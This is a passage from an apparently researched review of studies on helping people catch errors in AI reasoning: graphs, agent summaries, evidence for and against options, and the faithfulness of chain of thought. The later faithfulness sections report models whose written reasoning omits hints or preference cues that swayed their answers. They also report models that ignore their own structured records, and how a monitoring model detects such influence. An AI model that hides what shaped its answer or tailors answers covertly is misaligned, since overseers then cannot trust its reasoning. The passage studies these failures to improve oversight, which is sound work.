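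| Change with graphs instead of text, in percentage points | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | −14 | about +11 (not significant) |
| Overrode a wrong AI and found the right answer | +13 | −23 |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | about +3 (not significant) | +19 |
| Responded appropriately, over all questions | about +3 (not significant) | −17 |

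(The figures marked "about" follow from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.)

On hard verbal puzzles, graphs reduced over-reliance by 20 points and raised the share of wrong answers that people corrected by 18 points. They made no reliable difference on easy ones, probably because people could solve those without help.

Graphs seem to have helped people tell good reasoning from bad, since over-reliance fell much more than under-reliance rose. The effect on people's overall performance was small because two thirds of the AI's reasoning was correct, and graphs did not help people accept the correct parts.

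On visual puzzles, graphs made people's judgments worse, even when the puzzles were easy. People corrected fewer errors and rejected much more of the correct reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that because the graphs described shapes in words, readers had to keep the picture in mind while working out what each box referred to. This fits both results, since people who find that too difficult will make mistakes in both directions. They also suggest that the neat diagrams gave people a false sense of understanding and made flawed reasoning seem credible, which could explain why people corrected fewer errors but not why they rejected more correct reasoning. Participants spent less time on each question with graphs, 28 seconds compared with 37, which may mean that some of them gave up on checking. Several asked for colours or highlights on the picture itself.

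The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On verbal puzzles, graphs reduced over-reliance on the AI by about 20 points among people who scored high on this trait and made no reliable difference among those who scored low. Across both kinds of puzzle, however, graphs also made high scorers more likely to reject correct reasoning, so part of the reduction may have come from a greater readiness to disagree with the AI.

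### Tidy graphs for wrong answers

Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues checked the quality of the graphs. They generated 120 graphs supporting correct answers and 60 supporting wrong ones, and two people examined each graph. Only five of the 180 had structural faults, all of them surplus links in one kind of logic puzzle. The graphs supporting wrong answers were as well formed as the others, so readers can't use neatness as a sign of good reasoning.

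The faults were in the content. Among the 60 graphs for wrong answers:

- 30 drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence
- 26 contained false evidence
- 10 left out an important constraint.

A few had more than one of these problems. Almost none of the graphs for correct answers had any of them, although 15 contained unnecessary steps and 10 included claims about the pictures that nobody could reliably check.

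Wrong conclusions were most common in the verbal puzzles, and false evidence was most common in the visual ones, which may help explain the experiment's results. A graph puts a conclusion next to the statements it is based on, so a reader can see when it doesn't follow from them. It helps much less when one of those statements is false, because the reader has to check it against the source.

The manager's two problems differ in the same way. The mistake about the fillets is a bad inference, and a graph would put the numbers 4, 12 and 46 side by side. The mistake about the freezer door comes from false evidence, so the diagnosis would be wrong even if every link in the graph were sound.

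This explanation goes beyond what the experiment tested, since Wang and colleagues did not report results for each kind of error. The researchers also picked the wrong answers at random and had the model argue for them, which may produce clumsier reasoning than a model's own mistakes do.

### Why the results differ

| | Lim and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
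| Participants | 50 people from university classes | 125 undergraduates | 204 adults recruited online |
| Formats each person saw | Six | One | One |
| Same reasoning in every format | No | Yes | Yes |
| Problems | Arithmetic, logic and factual questions | School mathematics | Verbal and visual puzzles |
| Share of reasoning that was wrong | 43% | 90% | 33% |

The share of wrong answers alone could reverse a result. Suppose the hit and false-alarm rates that Lim and colleagues found for the chain of thought and Plan-and-Solve stayed the same while the share of wrong answers changed. The proportion of correct verdicts would be:

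| Share of answers that are wrong | Chain of thought | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment | 92% | 94% |
| 1 in 3, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment | 92% | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 82% |

Zhou and colleagues' experiment had so few correct solutions that it was unlikely to detect the extra false alarms that Lim and colleagues attribute to structured formats.

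The difficulty of the task also matters. Lim and colleagues' participants caught more than nine in ten errors in every format, so structure could not have helped much. Zhou and colleagues' participants had more room for improvement, getting about a quarter of their verdicts wrong with plain text. Wang and colleagues found a benefit only on hard verbal puzzles. These results suggest that graphs are worth using only when readers would otherwise struggle to follow the logic.

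The formats also show different things. Plan-and-Solve shows what the model intends to do and then what it did, while the graphs in the other two experiments show which statements or quantities each result depends on. In the manager's case, an arrow from 4 and 12 to 46 would show which calculation to check, but a plan to "find the total" doesn't help anyone see that the total is wrong. Dependency graphs may therefore help people find errors more than plans do. This is a guess, because no experiment has compared the two for the same reasoning, but it fits all three sets of results better than the idea that more structure is simply better or worse.

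It may also have mattered that Wang and colleagues' participants answered each question themselves before seeing the AI's reasoning. They could compare the reasoning with their own answers, so someone who goes straight to the graph may gain less from it.

Wang and colleagues' experiment deserves the most weight of the three. It had the most participants, presented the same content as text and as graphs, and measured both kinds of mistake with a reasonable mix of right and wrong answers. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that argument graphs can help people catch faulty logic in difficult verbal problems. However, it is only one experiment, and its puzzles had definite answers and supplied all the relevant facts.

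### Do people like the formats that help them?

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred structured formats but judged better with plain text. The preference was slight. Of the 50 participants, 13 chose Plan-and-Solve as the most helpful format overall, 11 chose the chain of thought and 11 chose Least-to-Most. The chain of thought was the most common choice for the format that made it easiest to detect errors (16 people) and to understand how the model had solved the problem (21 people).

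Least-to-Most got the most votes for making errors easy to locate (13) and for encouraging critical thought (16), but it also had the highest false-alarm rate. A format that makes people feel they are thinking critically may lead them to criticise sound reasoning, though with only five false alarms, the evidence for this is only suggestive.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between how much graphs helped people and how much people liked them. On verbal puzzles, where graphs helped, people rated graphs about 0.8 points lower than text for satisfaction on a seven-point scale and found them harder to use. On visual puzzles, where graphs did harm, people rated graphs 0.7 points higher than text for satisfaction and 1.0 higher for engagement. Nobody saw both formats, so these are differences between groups and don't show which format people would choose.

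Comments from the verbal group suggest that a useful format might be unpopular because people blame it for the errors it helps them see. One participant wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic", and stopped trusting the AI after that. About 23% of the people who used graphs for verbal puzzles linked their opinion of the design to whether the AI's reasoning was accurate, compared with 6% of those who used them for visual puzzles.

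The format people prefer can also be the one they perform best with. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the graph had the best results and the highest satisfaction ratings, while plain text came last on both. But users' preferences don't reliably show which format works best, so a company has to measure how many errors they catch with each one.

### Longer reasoning

Many models now produce reasoning much longer than four or five steps of arithmetic. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that one small model averaged more than 15,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per mathematics question. The paper's system uses a second model to divide this reasoning into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and summarize each one. Readers see the phases as blocks or along a timeline and can click through to the original text.

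In a test with 18 people, participants understood the reasoning better with either display than with the raw text, and felt it took less effort. The questions were mostly about how the reasoning went, such as what strategy the model had used, when it became confident and how much of its reasoning was checking. Participants also judged whether the final answer was correct, but each saw only three problems, and the researchers planted no errors. People probably need to find their way around a long piece of reasoning before they can find a mistake in it, and the experiment is evidence only that the displays help with the first step.

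The team also tried a diagram of boxes and arrows on four experts and dropped it before the main test. In dense reasoning, the lines crossed and readers had to hunt for the next box, so the diagram was no better than reading from left to right or top to bottom. The graphs in the other experiments may therefore not work as well with hundreds of steps.

There is some demand for better tools for reviewing AI reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents an interactive system for diagnosing errors in chains of thought. Its designers first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and eight said they sometimes or often review the reasoning. The designers chose these users for their experience, so most users may well check less.

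Professionals who work with documents might get more from a structure that leads back to the sources. The four experts who discussed GroundWork with Vink and colleagues saw value in this. One, an immunologist, always looks up the paper behind a claim, while another, a business executive, relies on spot checks. In a scenario the researchers wrote to illustrate the system, a scientist asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients and gets 16 pieces of evidence in favour and four against. Colouring the evidence by source shows that 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice. The scenario doesn't test whether a new user would notice this problem.

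### Checking an agent's work

When an agent has spent several minutes browsing the web, the overseer has to check its actions as well as its argument. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its main actions in order, a written answer with links from its claims to annotated screenshots, and a checklist of requirements with a list of assumptions. The researchers made all the summaries by hand, and participants could also open the agent's full record.

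| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7 minutes |
| Answer with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9 minutes |

People did worst with the flowchart, which, like Plan-and-Solve, shows what the system did rather than what its answer depends on. They made the best judgements with the list of requirements and assumptions, which was also the most popular format on average. One participant liked the list because it showed "what it seemed to be unable to find", whereas the other summaries gave an impression of confidence that the agent's work didn't justify.

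This is only weak evidence for the list. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. People using the list also took the longest on wrong answers. They consulted the agent's full record more often, and that may be what helped them.

The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it against the original with another 12 participants. With the new interface, people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to be meaningful in such a small study. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

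The time saved would help someone supervising many agents, but the extra confidence could cancel out the benefit if it stops people from looking again or asking a colleague. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a related comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers, in which the choice of method affected how often people encountered a problematic action more than it affected their ability to correct one.

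## Does evidence for and against each option stop people following a wrong AI?

The plans, graphs and summaries in those experiments all came with the AI's answer, and people had to decide whether to accept it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed that an AI instead withhold its answer and give people the evidence for and against whichever answers they want to consider. He called this Evaluative AI.

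### Bluster and Prudence

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who have equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

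Most AI systems that explain their advice work like Bluster. They recommend one option, give the evidence for it and explain why the others are wrong. Miller argues that this focuses people's attention on the recommended option. Someone who doubts that option gets little help judging the alternatives, because the system doesn't give the evidence for them.

The model's original diagnosis of the freezer follows this pattern, recommending a leak and ruling out the door. Evaluative AI might work like this:

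1. The system shows a shortlist of plausible causes without recommending one.
2. The manager selects the leak. In its favour, the motor ran without cooling. Against it, the temperature was steady until 22:00, whereas a slow leak would probably have warmed the freezer over several days.
3. She selects the open door. In its favour, the temperature began to rise five minutes after someone used the door. Against it, the system reports that the door then stayed closed.
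4. She makes up her own mind or looks for more evidence.

The system has still misread the door log, but the manager now has reason to doubt the leak and suspect the door, so she is more likely to open the log herself. If the shortlist omits the door and she doesn't think of it, she gets no such hint.

Evaluative AI has more in common with ACH than with a recommendation, but all three divide the work differently:

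| | Recommendation with explanation | Competing-hypotheses matrix | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the hypotheses? | The AI chooses one | The analyst lists them all at the start | The person chooses which to explore, sometimes from the AI's shortlist |
| What evidence appears? | Evidence for the recommendation and against its rivals | Every item, rated against every hypothesis | Evidence for and against the chosen hypothesis |
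| Who weighs it? | The AI | The analyst, guided by a count of inconsistencies | The person |

A matrix puts the hypotheses side by side, so it's easier to see which evidence separates them. Looking at one hypothesis at a time gives people less to read at once, but they have to remember what they learned about the others.

Miller bases his case partly on research into how experts make decisions. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, those who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better.

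He recommends Evaluative AI for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about. He acknowledges that people who ignore an AI's explanations may ignore its evidence too, and that weighing evidence usually takes more effort than accepting a recommendation.

### House prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people recruited online. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, using six facts such as its age, location and construction quality. A simple statistical model also made a prediction for each house, and the researchers chose the houses so that it was right about six and wrong about six.

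The model's evidence took the form of a number for each fact, called its weight of evidence:

weight = log [*P*(fact | this price) / *P*(fact | any other price)]

Suppose 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 20% of the rest. Being old then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a low price. If the percentages were reversed, the weight would be −1.1. Unlike the ACH score, this method gives supporting evidence as much influence as contrary evidence.

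One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it, and a second saw only that evidence. To test Miller's idea, the third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence about the hidden prediction | Evidence about every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
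| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. In the two groups that didn't see the prediction, over-reliance and under-reliance measure how often people's choices happened to match it.

People who saw evidence about every price followed fewer wrong predictions than those who saw the AI's prediction, but rejected slightly more correct ones. They also had significantly better Brier scores than both other groups, and took no longer.

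People given evidence for and against each option were more willing to disagree with the model and better at telling when it was wrong. If disagreeing with a wrong prediction counts as a hit and disagreeing with a correct one as a false alarm, their group averages give a *d′* of about 0.61, compared with 0.28 for people who saw the prediction. Hiding the prediction without giving evidence about the alternatives made people disagree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and that group's *d′* was only 0.12.

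However, when the model was wrong, people who saw evidence about every price chose its answer 53% of the time, although they were never shown that answer. Random guessing would have matched it 33% of the time. The evidence came from the same model as the prediction, so it usually supported the same answer. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Everyone chose medium, but the right answer was high. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence".

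All three groups also had poor Brier scores. Someone who gave every chosen answer a 50% probability would have scored 0.25, better than any group's average. This is partly because the researchers had picked many houses that the model got wrong. No group worked without the model, so the experiment can't show whether any of the displays was better than no help at all.

In a follow-up, 95 new participants explained their choices. For 10 of the 12 houses, those who saw evidence about every price used the evidence more than the other groups did. They also noticed when two prices had similar support, and could see from this that the model was uncertain. People who saw only the evidence about the hidden prediction often ignored it, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it referred to.

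### Incomes

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts, including age, education and working hours, about each of four real individuals and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates.

Kornowicz included a group with no help. People in the Evaluative AI group could press one button to see the evidence for an above-median income and another to see the evidence against it.

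| Help from the AI | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| All the evidence | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and all the evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence behind buttons) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The Evaluative AI group had the worst average Brier score, close to the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that, compared with no help, Evaluative AI did somewhere between 0.01 better and 0.07 worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Evaluative AI did harm, but a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

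Only 57 of the 91 people in the Evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round. When participants later described how they had made their decisions, those without help mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, while those with Evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that people with any form of AI help may have left some of the thinking to it, which is what Miller hoped to prevent. They may also have mentioned fewer facts because they had the AI to write about too.

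### What might explain the conflict?

The most obvious difference between the studies is that Le and colleagues showed the evidence on screen, while Kornowicz had people ask for it. Kornowicz's participants did better on average when all the evidence was visible (0.185) than when they had to click buttons to see it (0.230; lower is better). Miller wanted people to control what they see, but some may use that control to skip the evidence.

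The recommendations also differed. The house-price model gave a single price category, even when the prediction was uncertain. The income model gave a probability, such as 55%, so people could already see how confident to be in the prediction. Evidence about the alternatives adds less when the recommendation itself shows uncertainty.

Another difference is the number of options. With only two possible answers, evidence against an above-median income is evidence for a below-median one, so anyone who saw both sides of the evidence about one answer had seen everything about the other. With three house prices, people could learn more by looking at each one.

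How often the model was wrong may matter most. The house-price model was wrong half the time, while the income model would have misclassified five of the 20 individuals in Kornowicz's sample. Suppose the over-reliance and under-reliance that Le and colleagues measured stayed the same while the model's accuracy changed. People would respond appropriately, agreeing with correct predictions and disagreeing with wrong ones, this often:

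| Share of predictions that are wrong | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence about every price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 54% | 61% |
| 1 in 4 | 68% | 68% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 73% |

The advantage disappears at the income model's error rate. This calculation applies figures from one task to another, so it shows only that both results could be right. Kornowicz's participants also judged only four individuals each, so their scores are noisy and they had little practice with the display.

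### Arguments from a language model

Both experiments used simple statistical models, which can list the facts that influenced a prediction but can't write an argument. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested written arguments from a language model. It asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and to choose which law each post broke.

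One group saw a single highlighted law with a short reason. A second group saw arguments for and against several laws, with none highlighted, and a third had no AI. Each person in the two AI groups reported two illegal posts, one with correct AI help and one with help in which the researchers had planted an error.

| | One recommended law | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right law when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
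| Chose the right law when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point advantage when the AI was wrong is large. The five-point disadvantage when it was right could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. If both differences are real, the arguments increase correct choices overall when the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven.

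The arguments helped most when the wrong law was plausible, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. They helped much less, if at all, when the law was clearly irrelevant, because people rarely fell for those errors. This is encouraging, since overseers are more likely to miss plausible mistakes.

The planted errors were more blatant for people with a recommendation, though, because they saw the wrong law highlighted. The others saw stronger arguments for the wrong law and weaker ones for the alternatives, but got no recommendation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from removing the highlight rather than adding the arguments. A fourth group that saw the same arguments with one law highlighted would help separate these effects.

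The right law was also always among the options, and people could read the post for themselves. An overseer may have neither advantage.

Participants also had to explain why the post was illegal. Two trained raters found these explanations no better when participants saw arguments for and against than when they saw a recommendation or had no AI help. Overseers who must justify their decisions to others may therefore need a different kind of help.

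*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building future versions of evaluative AI on computational argumentation, which uses formal rules to work out how arguments support and attack one another. Several models could then contribute evidence and challenge one another's hypotheses. That might expose an error that only one model makes, but not one they all share.

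### Is checking worth the effort?

More than a third of Kornowicz's Evaluative AI group didn't always open the evidence, even though it took only a click. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that skipping an explanation can be a strategic choice, because people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain.

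A simplified version of this account says that checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *h* × *M* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *h* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *M* is the harm from accepting it and *C* is the cost of checking. Suppose a needless visit from a technician costs $200, one diagnosis in ten is wrong, and the manager would catch half of the errors by reading the evidence. Reading it is then worth $10 to her. If the model improves until only one diagnosis in a hundred is wrong, reading the evidence is worth $1, and she may reasonably stop.

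Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit from a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where finding the exit without help took much more effort, but made no difference in easy ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were easier to follow and when they could earn more for being right. The experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this pattern, since graphs helped with hard verbal puzzles but not easy ones.

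This account may also explain why many earlier studies found that explanations didn't help. If an AI estimates the calories in a meal by listing its ingredients, checking the list takes about as much effort as making an estimate without the AI. People may then accept the answer or ignore the AI.

The AI's answer to a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone can follow the suggested path and see whether it hits a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. On this view, an accurate account of a model's reasoning is of little use to an overseer who can't check the answer.

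The house-price experiment is a partial counterexample. Participants couldn't check any of the model's evidence against actual sales, but seeing evidence about the alternatives still helped them judge when the model was uncertain. Such evidence helps only when it reflects the model's uncertainty. When the evidence was deceptive, people would have needed something outside the display to discover the mistake.

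More recent work with language models supports the emphasis on checking. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. People can check a source, and they can tell from an inconsistency that something is wrong without any outside information.

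A link from "the door closed at 21:55" to the log entry might therefore help the freezer manager more than three more arguments about the door. It would make the claim that matters easier to check, while the extra arguments would give her more to read.

### Making people think first

Another approach, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In experiments published in 2021, they tested three designs. One showed the recommendation only on request, another made people decide before they saw it, and a third made them wait 30 seconds. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, people followed fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer correct ones. Miller notes that people's overall performance did not improve significantly, and that they liked these designs least.

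Miller thinks cognitive forcing improves on the usual approach, but compares it to Bluster pausing before giving an opinion. The person has more time to think but still gets no evidence for the other options.

People may sometimes do better without an explanation. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care doctors and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions from pictures. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw explanations, including text from a language model (Digital Health Insights, 2026). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the language model's explanations made people more confident even when the AI was wrong, and that people often found vague explanations more convincing. The doctors resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and performed best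 when they saw only the prediction.

One likely reason for the difference is that doctors can compare an explanation with what they already know. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* suggests that people with less experience may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. But even the doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

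These explanations supported only the AI's prediction, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to evidence on both sides. It does support asking overseers to commit to an answer first, if they know enough to form a sensible one. But Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who made their own assessment first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

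*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of this approach at a Norwegian hospital. The researchers followed a team for 18 months as it developed an AI system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers tried several ways of explaining how the model worked, but none satisfied the clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction, which the clinicians could examine and compare with their own assessment, won their trust.

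In the trial, clinicians saw the prediction only after they had decided on an infant's treatment, as the hospital required, so they always had their own judgement to compare it with. But the trial involved only nine infants and was about what made clinicians trust the system, not whether they could tell when it was wrong.

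## Does a completed format show how the model reached its answer?

The Norwegian clinicians could compare a prediction with their own assessment without knowing how the model had produced it. Checking whether an argument is sound is a different task from finding out what determined the model's answer. A structured format can help with one and be useless for the other, even though it seems to help with both because the output looks like a record of the model's thinking.

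Suppose the freezer manager mentions in her request that the last breakdown was a refrigerant leak. The model chooses a leak because of that remark, then fills in a competing-hypotheses matrix to match. She can still find the misread door entry by checking each cell against the logs. But the table doesn't include her remark, so it doesn't show why the model chose a leak. If she had mentioned a faulty thermometer instead, she might have received an equally tidy table that pointed to the thermometer.

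If a model fills in a table to match a reader's hunch and she checks all of it, how the model produced it hardly matters, since a sound argument is sound wherever it came from. If she checks only a few cells, she may mistake the table for independent support for her hunch. She also can't use the table to predict what the model will do next time.

Researchers who use chain of thought often also treat it as a way to interpret the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought did this, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

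### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is how far written reasoning reflects what determined the model's answer. Researchers usually test it by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed an answer to an authority, for example, or arranged the worked examples so that the correct options followed a pattern. These additions swayed the models, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged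 the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so low faithfulness isn't a fixed property of such models. When the hint was the user's suggestion, as in the manager's case, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

A cruder keyword count is more relevant to structured formats, because a matrix or an argument map is normally part of the answer. Young found an acknowledgement in the models' preliminary reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the text of the answer in only about 28.6%. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, although an answer is also shorter and is meant to justify a conclusion.

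These percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

An agent can also pick up hints that the overseer never sees. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with material that revealed the user's preference, either in the user's message or in something a software tool returned, such as an email chain. The material either summarised the preference or left the model to infer it.

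Gema and colleagues took answers that followed the preference and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor them. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the preference came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. So if the freezer agent tailors its answer to an old email in which the owner complains about refrigerant, its reasoning is less likely to record that than if the manager had made the same complaint to it directly.

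### Informative without being faithful

Calling reasoning unfaithful because it doesn't mention a hint is a strict standard, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning one. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model doesn't need to write down a hint it can use without intermediate steps, but if using the hint takes several steps, the model will probably write some of them down.

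*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) replaced GPT-4's written steps with random ones. Accuracy on addition fell only from 100% to 99.4%, because the model could add without the steps, but accuracy on multiplication fell from 86% to 4%.

METR gave three models maths problems they couldn't solve, together with clues to the answers. One clue, a note in a software record, gave the answer as the length of a line of dummy Latin plus 4,002. METR examined 21,272 attempts in which the clue was too complicated for the model to use without writing something down. Only three attempts plausibly contained neither the model's steps nor a mention of the clue.

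METR also had a second model read the reasoning and judge whether the first had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the cases where none was. It still detected 99% when the clues were so simple that models could use them without writing about them. The reasoning therefore contained evidence that a model had used a clue even when the model didn't say so.

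This is good evidence that unfaithful reasoning can still be worth reading, but METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them more open about doing so. Also, if only one answer in a hundred relied on a clue, about four in five of the reader's flags would be false alarms.

The result also concerns free reasoning, which can include stray remarks, false starts and sudden changes of direction. A matrix's fixed cells leave no room for these, so an overseer who sees only the matrix may not have the traces that METR's reader relied on.

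### Changing a cell

Few studies have directly compared the faithfulness of structured formats and free text, and none seems to have done so for lists of hypotheses or competing-hypotheses matrices. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers alter a completed structure and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the completed structure. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a checklist, with a set number of points for each item, and then states the total. The researchers flip some of the entries and ask for the mark again. If the model works from the checklist, it should give the new total.

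| Structure | Answer matched the model's own structure | Answer matched both before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Marking checklist | 63% | 46% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a factual claim | 70% | 46% |
| Query to look up facts in a table | 29% | 22% |
| Step-by-step record of a program running | 46% | 23% |

(These are averages of the published figures for 12 open-weight models.)

An answer that agrees with its structure is therefore weak evidence that the model used the structure to reach it. The clearest case is the largest model Somov and colleagues tested, which has 235 billion parameters. Its answers matched its own record of the running program 74% of the time, but they matched both before and after an edit to the record only 16% of the time. The model could probably work out the result from the program itself, so it had little need for the record.

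The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. An overseer who fixes the door row and asks the freezer model to answer again may therefore find that the answer doesn't change. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the corrections were made on problems where the model had already gone wrong, which may be harder.

Strongly worded instructions to trust the edited structure helped little and sometimes made things worse. It worked much better when the model only had to pass its checklist or query to a separate program that calculated the answer, which nearly eliminated the gap between the two columns in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of the calculation, though the more capable models seem to have bypassed the record on the programming task.

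A company could do the same with a matrix by letting software rank the hypotheses from the cells, which would guarantee that the conclusion follows from the table. But the manager's remark about the last breakdown could still have influenced the model when it wrote "fits" under the leak, and the table wouldn't show that influence.

Sometimes a model writes out sound reasoning but gives an answer that did not come from it. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to write their reasoning as a graph of calculations that a computer can run. In one set of school maths problems, they redefined the arithmetic signs, so that "3 + 4" might mean 3 + 4 − 2. They told the models the new rules and asked for both a graph and an answer. For one model, running the graph gave the correct result 44% of the time, but the model's written answer was correct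 only 0.2% of the time. In 42% of cases, the written answer was the one to the original problem, which the model had presumably memorised. Checking a correct graph would not have shown a reader where the written answer came from.

Training helped on other problems. On competition maths, rewarding the models for correct graphs and for answers that agreed with those graphs raised the share that passed the editing test from 21% to 40%. Senatorov and colleagues compared only different ways of producing graphs, so their results don't show that graphs are more faithful than prose.

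Models that judge other models' work have a related problem. *RubricBench* (2026) gave them correct checklists written by people. One judge noted that response B failed the requirement for a complete, reusable version, then chose B anyway because it explained the problem better. Some human analysts in the tribe experiment did much the same with their own tables.

### What the form costs the model

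A required format can also affect the quality of the answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that language models reasoned significantly worse when they had to reply in formats such as JSON, which puts information in labelled fields that software can read. Their reasoning generally got worse as the formats got stricter.

The company .txt, which makes software for producing such output, soon disputed this. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the structured and unstructured tests had used different prompts. One structured prompt included an instruction to use "the tool" but no tool name, mention of JSON or list of fields to fill in. With better prompts, the same small model scored one to four points higher with structure on all three disputed tasks. The company stands to gain from that result, and the margins are small, but the complaint about the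 prompts is fair.

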